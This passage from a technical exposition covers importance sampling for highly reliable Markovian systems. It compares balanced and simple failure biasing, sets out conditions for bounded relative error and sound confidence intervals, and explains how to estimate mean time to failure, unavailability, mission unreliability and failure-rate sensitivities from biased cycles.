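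A more realistic system gives a result close to that figure. L'Ecuyer and Tuffin study a computer from Shahabuddin's paper that has the same layout as IBM's balanced system and fails when any of its ten groups of components has a second failure. They put γ at about 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ and the variance under balanced biasing at 5.8 × 10⁻⁸, so the relative error is 4.3. A 5% standard error then takes about 7,400 cycles, compared with about 7 million for ordinary simulation.

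The simulation effort rises with the number of component types because balanced biasing spreads the failures over all of them, whether or not they matter. It rises much faster if a breakdown takes many failures. Nicola and colleagues describe this spreading as wasted probability, which can hurt performance in systems with high redundancy.

Nakayama's example with two duplicated types and a single, far more reliable component shows the waste. The two paths through the duplicated types have true probability ε/2 each, and γ ≈ ε. Three failure transitions are possible in state 0 and in each state with one component down, so the simulation follows each of these paths with probability 1/3 × p/3 = p/9. Each contributes (ε/2)² × 9/p = 9ε²/(4p) to the second moment, so the relative error is √(9/(2p) − 1), or about 2.8 at p = 0.5. (Nakayama's preprint has 9/p instead of 9/(2p), which would give 4.1,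 but its path probabilities lead to the smaller value.) A third of all simulated cycles begin with the failure of the single component and end at once, although that path's share of γ is only ε/4.

Simple biasing happens to have bounded relative error on this system too, even though the failure rates have different orders, and its relative error at p = 0.5 is about 2.3. Balanced biasing needs about 50% more cycles than simple biasing, which is a modest increase for protection against the kind of error that simple biasing made in the example with types A and B. An analyst would already have to know a good deal about how the system fails to tell beforehand that this protection was unnecessary.

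The theorem holds for any fixed positive shares, not just equal ones, because the proof uses only the fact that each failure transition's simulated probability does not vanish with ε. An analyst who knows which failures are dangerous can therefore give them larger shares. But L'Ecuyer and Tuffin show that the relative error cannot tend to zero under simple or balanced biasing. One reason is that a fixed fraction of cycles return to state 0 and contribute zero to the estimate, however small ε becomes.

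### Choosing p

The theorem holds for any fixed p strictly between 0 and 1. Nakayama also allows p to vary with ε, as long as it converges to such a value. He recommends choosing p between 0.5 and 0.9, based on experiments by Goyal and colleagues. Reijsbergen and colleagues call 1/2 the typical choice.

In the limit of small ε, a larger p is always better for a path that contains only failures. In the running example the simulated probabilities of the two paths are p³/16 and p/4, and the second moment is

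(576/p³ + 256/p) ε⁶.

Raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the relative error from 5.0 to 2.1 and the number of cycles needed for a 5% standard error from 10,000 to about 1,800. Most of the gain comes from the type-A path, whose sampling probability includes a factor of p for each of its three biased failures. At p = 0.25, the same precision would take about 77,000 cycles.

This formula suggests setting p as close to 1 as possible, but it leaves out the loops of failure and repair that can make the variance infinite, as they can under simple biasing.

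A system with three identical components is small enough to work out exactly. Suppose that each component fails at rate 0.05, that repairs happen at a total rate of 1, and that the system goes down when all three components have failed. There is only one type, so simple and balanced biasing coincide. With one component down, the next jump is a failure with probability δ₁ = 0.1/1.1, and with two down, with probability δ₂ = 0.05/1.05. The chain can go back and forth between these two states any number of times before the system fails or the cycle ends. Each such loop multiplies a path's term in the second moment by

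ρ = δ₁²(1 − δ₂)²/(p(1 − p)).

Summing the geometric series over the number of loops gives a second moment of δ₁²δ₂²/(p²(1 − ρ)) if ρ is below 1, and an infinite one otherwise. The probability γ is about 0.0047, and the relative error per cycle depends on p as follows.

| p | Relative error per cycle |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 |
| 0.94 | 0.30 |
| 0.99 | 1.6 |
| 0.995 | infinite |

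Ordinary simulation has a relative error of 14.5 on this system. The best p is about 0.94, and 0.99 is no better than 0.5. When p is above about 0.992, the variance is infinite. The estimator is still unbiased, and the program will print a finite standard error despite the infinite variance.

The best value of p moves towards 1 as failures become rarer. For this system the best 1 − p is roughly δ₁/√2, so if the components failed a hundred times less often, the best 1 − p would be about 0.0007. In the IBM experiments of 1988, the best biasing parameters were also closer to 1 at the lower failure rates. In the running example at ε = 0.001, repeated loops between (1,0) and (2,0) are enough to make the variance infinite once 1 − p falls below about 0.000018. That is twice the threshold for simple biasing, because balanced biasing gives the type-A failure only half of p.

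In a large model nobody can calculate the best p this way. Setting p too high may make the variance infinite, while setting it too low increases the variance by a limited and predictable amount. For a path with k biased failures and no repairs, using 0.5 where 0.9 would have been safe multiplies the path's contribution to the second moment by 1.8^k, which is about 6 for three failures. It therefore makes sense to choose p cautiously, unless a breakdown takes so many failures that 1.8^k is itself large.

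The choice also depends on what else the cycles are used to estimate. Goyal and colleagues used 0.5 when they estimated both a rare quantity and an ordinary one, such as cycle length, from the same biased cycles. They used 0.9 when they simulated the two separately and used the biased cycles only for the rare one.

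## What must any biasing scheme satisfy, and are its confidence intervals sound?

Balanced failure biasing is only one way to choose the simulated probabilities. An analyst can check whether another scheme has bounded relative error by comparing the order of each failing path's true probability with the order of its probability in the simulation. The same comparison helps to show whether she can trust the confidence interval. That is a separate question because the program has to estimate the variance from the same cycles it uses to estimate γ.

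### A test that uses only the orders

Suppose a failing path has original order a and sampled order b, where these letters no longer count failed components. Its true probability P is roughly proportional to ε^a and its simulated probability Q to ε^b, so its weight P/Q has order a − b. The path adds P²/Q to the second moment, which is a term of order 2a − b.

When ε is small, a smaller exponent means a larger term. Since γ² has order 2r, a single path with 2a − b below 2r makes the second moment grow without limit relative to γ². Bounded relative error therefore requires

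2a − b ≥ 2r for every failing path,

which is the same as b ≤ 2(a − r).

For a most likely path to failure, a equals r, so b must be 0, which means the simulation must produce the path with a probability that does not vanish. A less likely path may become rare in the simulation, but each extra power of ε in its true probability allows at most two powers of ε in its simulated probability. Ordinary simulation has b = a, which gives 2a − b = r for a most likely path, so it fails the test. Under balanced failure biasing, b is 0 and a is at least r for every path, so every path passes.

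In the example with types A and B, r is 3. The type-B path has true probability 8ε³ and probability ε² under simple failure biasing, so a = 3 and b = 2. Then 2a − b is 4, below the 6 that the test requires, so the relative error grows like 1/ε, as calculated earlier. Balancing only the first jump would not be enough, because the second type-B failure would still have a simulated probability of order ε, and 2a − b would rise only to 5.

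If each type-B component fails at rate 4ε³ instead, the path has a = 5 and b = 4, so 2a − b = 6, the smallest value that satisfies the condition. This is why the type-B path added a fixed amount to the squared relative error in that case, even though its share of γ was negligible.

### Nakayama's conditions

Every term in the second moment is positive, so one bad path can ruin any importance sampling scheme, however well it samples the others. In *General conditions for bounded relative error in simulations of highly reliable Markovian systems*, Nakayama (1996) proved a necessary condition for any importance sampling scheme to have bounded relative error. He also proved a necessary and sufficient condition for a class of schemes that included all the failure biasing methods then in the literature.

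Sufficiency is the harder direction, because there are infinitely many failing paths and each could pass the test while their sum diverged. L'Ecuyer, Blanchet and colleagues (2010), in *Asymptotic Robustness of Estimators in Rare-Event Simulation*, deal with this by restricting the scheme: a transition whose true probability has order d must have a simulated probability of order d or lower. Simulation may then make a transition more common, but never rarer by a power of ε. Both simple and balanced failure biasing satisfy the restriction. (Their text quotes Nakayama's bound as b ≤ 2a − r, but their own general formula gives 2(a − r).)

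Under this restriction b is at most a, so 2a − b is at least a, and any path of order 2r or more meets the condition. A geometric series like the one used for balanced biasing bounds the total contribution of these paths. Only the orders from r to 2r − 1 need checking, and each contains finitely many paths. In the running example, these are orders 3, 4 and 5.

Under simple failure biasing, each failure after the first multiplies the weight by f(x)/p, which has the same order as the most common failure possible from x. The first jump and the repairs do not change the weight's order. The order of the weight, a − b, is therefore the sum of the orders of these most common failures along the path. Since 2a − b = a + (a − b), the test requires the order of the path plus the order of its weight to be at least 2r.

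In a balanced system with failures of order 1, the two orders are equal and the sum is 2a, so simple biasing always passes. The dangerous paths in an unbalanced system are short sequences of very rare failures, because they contain few factors of f(x)/p. Such a path can violate the bound even when it is not among the most likely paths to failure, which is why Nakayama's condition in *A Characterization of the Simple Failure-Biasing Method* includes some secondary paths.

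### Checking the condition on a large model

L'Ecuyer and colleagues describe their conditions as readily verifiable from the parameters of the model. In one sense they are, because an analyst can check them without going through the paths one by one. If each transition has length 2d − l, where d is its original order and l its sampled order, the smallest value of 2a − b is the length of the shortest path from state 0 to a failed state. Under the restriction on transitions no length is negative, so a standard shortest-path algorithm finds this value. The same algorithm finds r if each transition has length d.

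But the algorithm has to explore the states, and models that need simulation usually have too many. If a model is small enough for this check, a numerical solver can often compute γ directly. The analyst must also first assign a power of ε to each failure rate.

For a large model, the practical choice is a scheme that satisfies the requirements by construction, and this is the main practical argument for balanced biasing.

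### What a sound confidence interval requires

The usual 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 S/√n, where n is the number of cycles and S² is the sample variance of their weighted results. It relies on the average being close to normally distributed and on S² being close to the true variance, σ². Bounded relative error means that σ/γ stays bounded as failures become rarer, but it doesn't guarantee either condition.

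Tuffin (1999), in *Bounded normal approximation in simulations of highly reliable Markovian systems*, took up the first requirement. He used the Berry–Esseen theorem, which limits how far the distribution of an average can be from the normal distribution. Let Y be the weighted result of one cycle, and let F_n be the distribution function of the error in the average divided by its estimated standard error. With Φ for the standard normal distribution function, the theorem states that

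|F_n(x) − Φ(x)| ≤ C β₃/(σ³√n), where β₃ = E|Y − γ|³

and C is a constant that does not depend on the distribution of Y. The actual coverage of a confidence interval, meaning the probability that it contains γ, differs from the nominal coverage by at most twice this bound. An estimator has bounded normal approximation if β₃/σ³ stays below a fixed constant as ε tends to zero. A number of cycles that makes the bound small enough at one level of rarity then does so at every level.

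The order of β₃ follows from the same kind of calculation as before. A failing path adds P³/Q² to the third moment, a term of order 3a − 2b. The order of σ is also easy to find. In the most common kind of cycle, one component fails and the crew repairs it. Such a cycle keeps a non-vanishing probability under all the schemes considered here, and its result is zero, so it misses γ by the whole of γ. The variance therefore cannot shrink faster than γ². If the relative error is bounded, the variance cannot shrink more slowly either, so it has order 2r and σ³ has order 3r. Bounded normal approximation then requires

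3a − 2b ≥ 3r for every failing path.

The accuracy of S² depends on the fourth moment, because for large n

Var(S²) ≈ (E(Y − γ)⁴ − σ⁴)/n.

A path adds P⁴/Q³ to the fourth moment, and dividing by σ⁴ gives the requirement

4a − 3b ≥ 4r for every failing path.

Tuffin and colleagues call this property bounded relative error of the empirical variance. L'Ecuyer and colleagues prove more generally that the kth moment of Y, divided by γ^k, stays bounded if and only if b ≤ k(a − r)/(k − 1) for every failing path. The largest permitted b is 2(a − r) for k = 2, 3(a − r)/2 for k = 3 and 4(a − r)/3 for k = 4, and it approaches a − r as k increases. A path with b ≤ a − r has a weight of order at least r, so it satisfies the condition for every moment.

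### A small relative error with an unreliable interval

When r = 3, a path with a = 4 and b = 2 just passes the second-moment test, because 2a − b = 6 and the test requires at least 6. It fails the third-moment test, with 8 where 9 is needed, and the fourth-moment test, with 10 where 12 is needed.

A small change to the running example produces such paths. The components and their rates stay the same, but the system now goes down only when all four type-A components have failed, or when both type-B components and at least one type-A component have failed. To leading order, simple failure biasing with p = 0.5 gives the following:

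| Failures, in order | True probability | Simulated probability | Weight | Contribution to second moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, A, A | 6ε³ | 1/8 | 48ε³ | 288ε⁶ |
| A, B, B | 32ε⁴ | 8ε²/9 | 36ε² | 1152ε⁶ |
| B, A, B | 32ε⁴ | 2ε²/3 | 48ε² | 1536ε⁶ |
| B, B, A | 32ε⁴ | ε²/2 | 64ε² | 2048ε⁶ |

The contributions add up to 5024ε⁶ and γ² is about 36ε⁶, so the relative error per cycle is about 11.8 for every small ε. Balanced biasing has a relative error of 11.3 on the same system, so relative error alone barely distinguishes the two schemes.

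Under simple biasing, however, the three paths through type B account for 94% of the second moment, and at ε = 0.001 they occur only about twice in a million cycles. A run of 10,000 cycles nearly always misses them, and its estimated standard error is then about 2.6%, when the true one is 11.8%. Estimating the variance itself to within 10% takes about 54 million cycles with simple biasing and about 12,500 with balanced biasing.

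The missing paths make up 1.6% of γ, and their effect on the confidence interval depends on the number of cycles. With 10,000 cycles, the missing 1.6% is smaller than the reported standard error, and a nominal 95% interval contains γ about 91% of the time. Running the simulation longer at first lowers the coverage, because the reported standard error shrinks while most runs still miss the paths. Coverage drops to about 61% with 100,000 cycles and 50% with 300,000, and it recovers only when the runs are long enough to include these paths regularly.

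The run length with the worst coverage depends on ε. With 0.3/ε² cycles, coverage is about 50% at every small ε, so no number of cycles is safe for the whole family of systems. If the run length stays at 300,000 cycles and ε falls to 0.0001, coverage returns to about 94%, because the missing paths then account for only 0.16% of γ. Although the intervals here are wrong, the typical estimate is off by less than 2%, whereas simple biasing in the original running example typically gave an estimate 57% too low.

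### The hierarchy of properties

Tuffin later observed in *On numerical problems in simulations of highly reliable Markovian systems* (2004) that earlier work had concentrated on reducing the variance without examining how well a simulation estimates it. He added two properties to the list. The mean is well estimated if the paths that supply the leading term of γ keep a non-vanishing probability in the simulation, and the variance is well estimated if the same holds for the outcomes that supply the leading term of σ².

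He proved that bounded normal approximation implies a well-estimated variance, which implies bounded relative error, which implies a well-estimated mean. None of these implications can be reversed. Tuffin and colleagues then placed bounded relative error of the empirical variance at the top of the chain. Here is the whole hierarchy in terms of orders, from strongest to weakest.

| Property | Condition on every failing path | Path with r = 3 that satisfies this condition but not the one above |
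|---|---|---|
| Bounded relative error of the empirical variance | 3b ≤ 4(a − r) | |
| Bounded normal approximation | 2b ≤ 3(a − r) | a = 5, b = 3 |
| Variance well estimated | b < 2(a − r), or b = 0 | a = 6, b = 5 |
| Bounded relative error | b ≤ 2(a − r) | a = 4, b = 2 |
| Mean well estimated | b = 0 if a = r | a = 4, b = 3 |

The modified example belongs in the fourth row because its relative error is bounded but its variance is badly estimated. Under simple biasing, the original running example has a = 3 and b = 2 for the type-B path, so even its mean is not well estimated.

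A path with a = 4 and b = 3 makes the relative error grow like ε^(−1/2), even though its share of γ shrinks in proportion to ε. A typical run misses the path, which leaves out very little of γ, but an occasional run with a huge weight drives up the theoretical variance. The relative error can therefore be unbounded because of the estimator's worst outcomes, even when the typical estimate is good.

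L'Ecuyer and colleagues separate the top two properties with a system that has two components of each of two types. Its most likely path to failure has order 6. On another path, a component of the rarer type fails first, with probability ε¹², and the second component of that type then fails with probability ε². Simple biasing leaves the first probability unchanged and raises the second to a constant, so the path's probability has order a = 14 without biasing and b = 12 with it. The path passes the second-moment test with 16, where at least 12 is needed, and the third-moment test with exactly the required 18, but it fails the fourth-moment test with 20, where 24 is needed.

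The same system shows that low variance does not guarantee bounded higher moments. Under another scheme in the same paper, the relative error tends to zero, but moments above the third still grow without limit relative to γ. Sampling the rare first failure with probability ε⁸ instead of ε¹² keeps these moments bounded relative to γ.

Unstable variance estimates also distort comparisons between methods, since researchers usually compare sample variances. A method can look more precise than another because its runs missed the paths that contribute most to its variance. L'Ecuyer and colleagues warn that a reliable comparison may take a huge number of runs, even if every method has bounded relative error.

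Logarithmic efficiency, another criterion from the rare-event literature, is equivalent to bounded relative error in highly reliable Markovian systems. It requires only that ln E(Y²)/ln γ tend to 2. In these systems E(Y²) and γ² both behave like powers of ε, so the ratio tends to 2 only if the powers are equal, which is also the condition for bounded relative error. Logarithmic efficiency is popular in queueing and finance, where probabilities often fall exponentially and bounded relative error is hard to achieve. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (Choi and Glynn, 2025) still describes efficient estimators as difficult to construct in practice, and studies how importance sampling behaves when the sampling distribution is not optimal.

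Allowing for computing time makes no difference either, as long as the mean length of a simulated cycle stays bounded. It can matter for other models. *New Measures of Robustness in Rare Event Simulation* (Cancela, Rubino and Tuffin, 2005) studies a method for estimating the probability that two points in a communication network are disconnected. The program randomly draws the number of successive sampled networks in which at least one of a few chosen routes is intact. It skips those networks and builds only the next one. The variance per sampled network is the same as in ordinary simulation, so the relative error is unbounded as failures become rarer. But the average work per network also shrinks, and with suitably chosen routes the relative error for a given amount of computing time stays bounded.

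### What balanced failure biasing guarantees

Under balanced failure biasing, every sampled order b is 0, so the method satisfies every condition in the table. All relative moments of the estimator stay bounded as ε tends to zero, so the method has bounded relative error, bounded normal approximation and a stable variance estimate for both balanced and unbalanced systems.

In the original running example with p = 0.5, the ratio β₃/σ³ is about 9.7 at every small ε. If the true σ were known, the Berry–Esseen bound with C = 0.8 would guarantee that a nominal 95% interval from 10,000 cycles contains γ at least 79% of the time. This is the worst case, and the real coverage should be much closer to 95%. The sample variance typically differs from the true variance by about 10%, so the reported standard error is off by about 5%.

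These guarantees hold for a fixed p as ε tends to zero. At a given failure rate, a value of p close to 1 can spoil the interval well before it makes the variance infinite. In the earlier system with three identical components, each loop between one and two failed components has true probability 0.0866 and simulated probability p(1 − p), so it multiplies a path's term in the kth moment by

0.0866^k / (p(1 − p))^(k−1).

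The moment is infinite once this factor reaches 1. The variance is finite for p up to about 0.992, the third moment up to about 0.974, and the fourth up to about 0.960. At p = 0.98, the variance is finite, but the simulation cannot estimate it reliably because the third and fourth moments are infinite. The variance is smallest at p = 0.94, which is not far below the range where this problem occurs, and this is another reason to choose p cautiously.

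High redundancy can undermine the guarantees even at a moderate p. L'Ecuyer and Tuffin ran balanced biasing for about a million cycles on their system with three component types and twelve units of each, at ε = 0.001. The system fails when fewer than two units of some type are working. The true γ is 3.9 × 10⁻²⁸, but balanced biasing gave an estimate of 1.8 × 10⁻⁴⁰. The variance they report implies a standard error of about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁰, so the upper end of a 95% interval is roughly twelve orders of magnitude below the true value.

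The theorems apply to this system, but a direct path to failure consists of eleven failures of the same type. With p = 0.5, balanced biasing follows such a path for a given type about once in 181 million cycles. That probability counts as order 0 because it does not depend on ε, but a run of a million cycles will almost certainly miss the path. The output does contain one warning sign, a standard error nearly as large as the estimate, which occurs when a single cycle supplies almost the whole total.

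### Checking coverage directly

Bounded normal approximation is sufficient for sound intervals but not necessary, so Cancela and colleagues suggest measuring coverage as well. For each of many independent runs, the analyst finds the lowest confidence level at which the interval contains γ. If the intervals are sound, these levels are spread uniformly between 0 and 1. If fewer than 95% of them are below 0.95, the nominal 95% interval covers γ too rarely.

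This check requires the true γ, so it is most useful on a smaller version of the model that a numerical solver can handle. It would have revealed the problem in the modified example if the trial used a run length that gives poor coverage. With 10,000 cycles, the analyst would have seen only a slight shortfall in coverage.

Some schemes choose the simulated probabilities by learning from a pilot run, so whether they achieve bounded relative error depends on chance. Tuffin and Ridder (2012), in *Probabilistic Bounded Relative Error for Rare Event Simulation Learning Techniques*, illustrate this by estimating the probability that an exponential variable with rate 1 is below 0.01. Their program drew 1,000 pilot samples, used them to choose a new rate for the exponential distribution, and then estimated the probability with a million samples at that rate. Over 100 repetitions, the final estimator's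 variance per sample ranged from 5.34 × 10⁻⁵ to 4.52 × 10⁻⁴, more than an eightfold difference. The chosen rate varies a great deal because the pilot run contains only about ten of the rare outcomes on average.

Tuffin and Ridder propose a weaker guarantee for such methods. For any probability below 1, there must be a constant that bounds the relative error with at least that probability, however small ε is. They prove that a learned scheme for a highly reliable Markovian system can achieve this if its transition probabilities are likely to be within constant factors of the ideal ones. But their definition doesn't limit the length of the pilot run, which may have to grow as failures become rarer.

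## How are lifetime, downtime and sensitivities estimated from biased cycles?

The probability γ describes a single cycle, but designers usually want to know how long the system will run before it first fails, what fraction of the time it will be down, whether it will survive a mission of a given length, and which components they should improve. Biased cycles help answer all of these questions, though the answers require other quantities besides γ.

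### Two ratios

Let T_F be the time of the first system failure and T_0 the time of the first return to state 0. If the system fails in its first cycle, T_F is the smaller of the two. Otherwise the chain is back in state 0 at time T_0 and, being Markovian, it has the same expected time to failure ahead of it as at the start. Therefore

E[T_F] = E[min(T_F, T_0)] + (1 − γ) E[T_F],

and solving for E[T_F] gives

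mean time to failure = E[min(T_F, T_0)] / γ.

Steady-state unavailability, the long-run fraction of time the system is down, is also a ratio of cycle averages:

unavailability = E[D] / E[T_0],

where D is the time spent in failed states during a complete cycle, including the part after the first system failure.

In the example with types A and B, suppose time is measured in hours and ε = 0.001. A cycle lasts about 250 hours on average, nearly all of which passes before the first component fails. Dividing this length by γ = 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ gives a mean time to failure of about 1.8 × 10¹⁰ hours, or two million years. A system failure lasts about an hour, so the unavailability is about 5.6 × 10⁻¹¹, or less than two thousandths of a second of downtime per year.

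For either ratio, the program can simulate the jump chain and count each visit to a state as lasting the mean time spent there, instead of drawing random waiting times. Goyal and colleagues note that this always reduces the variance.

### Separate cycles for the numerator and denominator

Only one term in each ratio involves a rare event. For the mean time to failure it is the denominator, γ, and for the unavailability it is the numerator, E[D]. The other term is close to the average length of an ordinary cycle, which biasing makes harder to estimate. Goyal and colleagues therefore use biased cycles to estimate the rare-event term and independent, unbiased cycles to estimate the other, a method they call measure-specific dynamic importance sampling. In their model with two identical components, the zero-variance distribution for the cycle length is almost the same as the original distribution.

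Sharing cycles can greatly reduce precision, as the A and B example shows. Without biasing, nearly every cycle consists of one type-A failure and its repair. Balanced failure biasing with p = 0.5 produces this sequence in a quarter of cycles and gives it a weight of 4. If that weight multiplies the whole duration, the estimate of E[min(T_F, T_0)] has a relative error of about 1.7 per cycle, compared with 0.0004 under ordinary simulation.

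Sharing also removes most of the benefit of a larger p. With separate cycles, raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the relative error per biased cycle of the mean time to failure from 5.0 to 2.1. The same increase lowers it only from 5.5 to 5.0 when cycles are shared, and no value of p brings it below about 4.1. At high p, uneventful cycles are rare in the simulation, although they account for nearly all of the numerator.

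Shahabuddin and colleagues found the same effect in their system with ten duplicated component types. The entries below give the half-width of the 99% confidence interval for the mean time to failure, relative to the estimate, at the lower of their two failure rates. Each entry used four million events.

| Both biasing parameters | Shared cycles | Separate cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60% | 0.42% |
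| 0.9 | 0.88% | 0.13% |
| 0.99 | 2.6% | 0.036% |
| 0.999 | 8.2% | 0.008% |
| 0.9999 | 26% | 0.007% |

When the numerator and denominator are estimated from separate cycles, the analyst must decide how to divide the computing time between them. If they have relative errors a and b per cycle and use n₁ and n₂ cycles, the squared relative error of the ratio is approximately a²/n₁ + b²/n₂. For a fixed total computing time, this is smallest when the time is divided in the proportion a to b, provided both kinds of cycle take equally long to simulate. Otherwise the best proportion is a√t₁ to b√t₂, where t₁ and t₂ are the times per cycle.

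In the A and B example, this rule would give the unbiased cycles only about one ten-thousandth of the computing time. Goyal and colleagues still reserved at least 10% for them, because a few cycles don't give a reliable estimate of the variance. Reserving 10% widens the confidence interval by only about 5%.

One set of biased cycles and one set of unbiased cycles can be used to estimate the ratios for both unavailability and mean time to failure. The two estimates have nearly the same relative precision because unavailability is roughly the mean length of a system failure divided by the mean time to failure.

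A ratio of two unbiased estimates is slightly biased. For the mean time to failure, the relative bias is approximately the squared relative error of the estimate of γ, the denominator. If that estimate has a standard error of 5%, the bias is about 0.25%, which is too small to matter. Reducing the variance of the estimate of γ also reduces the bias.

Goyal and colleagues found one unexplained problem with separate cycles. When they repeatedly estimated the unavailability of their balanced computing system, the 90% confidence intervals contained the true value close to 90% of the time, except in the longest runs with separate cycles, where coverage was 81%. A different random number generator and 200 repetitions gave 85%, still significantly too low. Their biasing rule concentrated on the most likely paths to failure, and they suspected that it was missing secondary paths that mattered only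 at very high precision. Missing such paths also made coverage fall with longer runs in the modified A and B example.

### Why not simply average the lifetimes?

Mean lifetime can also be estimated directly, by simulating the system until it fails, recording the time, and averaging many such lifetimes. Glynn, Nakayama and Tuffin (2017), in *On the Estimation of the Mean Time to Failure by Simulation*, compared this direct estimator with the ratio. Without importance sampling, the two perform almost equally well. A lifetime consists of cycles without a system failure followed by one in which the system fails, so the two estimates, computed from the same simulation, are equal at the moment of each system failure. For the same computing time, their relative errors are both about one divided by the square root of the number of system failures observed.

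Glynn and colleagues compared the two methods on a system with three types of component and three units of each, where each unit's failure rate was 0.001 times the repair rate. Simulating ten million lifetimes took about 470 times as much computing time as simulating ten million cycles, but the variance per cycle in the ratio method was about 480 times the variance per lifetime. As failure becomes rarer, the relative error of a single lifetime stays close to 1, but the lifetime takes longer to simulate.

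The equivalence breaks down once failure biasing comes in. Consider two identical components that each fail at rate ε, with repairs at rate 1, and a system that fails when both are down. With one component down, the next jump is a second failure with probability ε/(1 + ε), and suppose the simulation raises this to ρ. A simulated lifetime does not stop at state 0, so it can pass through that state any number of times, and each uneventful cycle multiplies the path's term in the second moment by

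1 / ((1 + ε)²(1 − ρ)).

The variance is finite only if this factor is below 1, so ρ must be less than about 2ε. The analyst can therefore at most double the true failure probability, but can safely raise it to one half with the ratio method.

The ideal ρ for the direct estimator is about 2ε³, far below the true probability. Long lifetimes contribute most to the mean, so the zero-variance simulation makes them more common. With this ρ, a single run at ε = 0.001 would take about a billion jumps. Even a ρ with the correct leading term, 2ε³, leaves too much variance for such long runs to be efficient. Glynn and colleagues recommend the ratio estimator for highly reliable Markovian systems.

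A related ratio works when components age and their lifetimes are not exponential, even though the system no longer starts afresh whenever all components are working. Glynn, Heidelberger and colleagues (1993), in *Efficient Estimation of the Mean Time Between Failures in Non-Regenerative Dependability Models*, began a new cycle whenever the last failed component returned to service. From each such state they ran one cycle with the original probabilities and four with biased ones, and they took the next starting state only from the unbiased cycle. Their 99% confidence intervals were all within ±10%, including in cases where ordinary simulation of the same number of cycles produced no system failures. They had no proof that the relative error stays bounded.

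### Failure within a fixed time

An aircraft computer only has to work until its flight ends, so it is judged by its unreliability, P(T_F ≤ t), for a mission of length t. This probability depends on the actual waiting times, which failure biasing does not change. In the A and B example at ε = 0.001, the components fail at a total rate Λ of about 0.004 per hour when all are working, so about 96% of simulated ten-hour missions would end before any component failed, whatever the value of p.

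Lewis and Böhm's forced transitions prevent this. Instead of the usual exponential distribution, the program draws the waiting time s from the exponential distribution truncated at t, which has density

Λe^(−Λs) / (1 − e^(−Λt)) for 0 ≤ s ≤ t.

The weight is then multiplied by 1 − e^(−Λt), the true probability that some component fails before time t. If the chain returns to state 0 at time u, the program can force the next failure to occur within the remaining time t − u. Goyal and colleagues stop forcing after a certain number of returns, because otherwise a run can go through unrealistically many cycles before time t.

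Conditioning replaces the random waits in state 0 with an exact calculation. The program simulates the biased jump chain until the system fails and draws waiting times only for the other states. Let H be their sum and k the number of visits to state 0. The total wait in state 0 is then a sum of k independent exponential times with rate Λ, and the run contributes its likelihood ratio multiplied by

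1 − Σ e^(−Λ(t−H)) (Λ(t − H))^j / j!, summed over j = 0, …, k − 1,

or zero if H exceeds t. This is the probability that the system fails by time t, given everything the program has simulated. For k = 1 it is 1 − e^(−Λ(t−H)).

Averaging out a source of randomness in this way never increases the variance compared with failure biasing alone. One set of simulated paths also gives estimates for every mission length t, and these always rise with t. Forcing needs different waiting times and weights for each t, and sampling error can make the estimated risk lower for a longer mission than a shorter one. In experiments, Goyal and colleagues found that the two methods were about equally precise for unreliability and that both helped most on short missions.

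For short missions, Nicola and colleagues report a matching theorem that balanced failure biasing combined with forcing has bounded relative error if the mission time t stays fixed as ε tends to zero. The theorem covers both unreliability and the expected fraction of the mission that the system spends down.

### Why long missions are harder

As ε falls, the average wait for the first component failure grows. Nicola and colleagues call a mission moderate if its length grows at the same rate as this wait, and large if it grows faster by at least one power of ε. A successful long mission contains many uneventful cycles, and biasing distorts each one, so the variance grows roughly exponentially with the number of simulated jumps.

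In the A and B example, a real cycle consists of one type-A failure and its repair with probability close to 1, but under balanced biasing with p = 0.5 a simulated cycle does so with probability only 1/4. Each such cycle before the system failure therefore multiplies a path's term in the second moment by about 4. The approximate relative errors per run at ε = 0.001, with the waits in state 0 conditioned out, are as follows.

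| Mission length (hours) | Expected number of cycles | Biasing with conditioning | Ordinary simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.4 | 4.4 | 13,400 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 21 | 4,200 |
| 2,500 | 10 | 2,800 | 2,700 |

By 2,500 hours, the biasing no longer has any advantage. Tuning p can sometimes make the estimates usable for moderate mission times, but Nicola and colleagues say that for long missions they are poor at any value of p.

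The way out is to return to single cycles. The number of cycles up to and including the first system failure has a geometric distribution with success probability γ, and each begins with an exponential wait at rate Λ. The sum of these waits is itself exponential, with rate γΛ. Since the time to system failure is at least as long as the waits it contains,

P(T_F ≤ t) ≤ 1 − e^(−γΛt).

The model gives Λ exactly, so the simulation only has to estimate γ, and the relative error in the example is again 5.0 instead of 2,800. The bound ignores the time spent outside state 0, about one hour in every 250, and at 2,500 hours it is only about half a per cent too high.

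For short missions the bound can be poor, because it leaves out the time that the later failures take. For a one-hour mission in the same example it is about 4.5 times too high, so forcing or conditioning is the better choice there. Cycle quantities also give a lower bound, and *Quick simulation methods for estimating the unreliability of regenerative models* develops this approach for large time horizons, where failure biasing and forcing are inefficient. Nicola and colleagues report that the upper and lower bounds approach the true unreliability for moderate and large missions as ε tends to zero.

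An analyst who wants an estimate of the unreliability instead of bounds can estimate its Laplace transform at several points and invert it numerically. The transform has an exact formula in terms of cycle quantities. Nicola and colleagues call the procedure a bit tedious but report good experimental results.

### Which component matters most?

A designer with a limited budget needs to know how much the system would gain if one type of component failed less often. This is a derivative with respect to a failure rate λᵢ, and the cycles that estimate γ can estimate it too. Differentiating γ = Σ P(ω) gives

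∂γ/∂λᵢ = Σ P(ω) Sᵢ(ω), where Sᵢ(ω) = ∂ ln P(ω)/∂λᵢ,

with both sums over the failing paths. The program adds up Sᵢ one jump at a time and averages I × Sᵢ, or I × L × Sᵢ if the cycles are biased. This is the likelihood ratio method for derivatives. It has a reputation for noisy estimates because the variance grows with the length of the simulated paths, but cycles in highly reliable systems are short.

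Multiplying the derivative by λᵢ gives the sensitivity, which measures the effect of a proportional change in the failure rate. In the A and B example, with λ_A and λ_B for the failure rates of a single component of each type,

γ ≈ 6λ_A³ + λ_B²/(2λ_A).

A 1% rise in λ_A reduces the mean time to failure by 1.71%, while a 1% rise in λ_B reduces it by 1.14%. The order is reversed for γ, which increases by about 0.71% for λ_A and about 1.14% for λ_B, because γ is a probability per cycle and doesn't reflect the shorter cycles that more frequent type-A failures cause. A designer who looked only at γ would therefore improve type B, even though the same percentage reduction in λ_A would lengthen the mean time to failure more.

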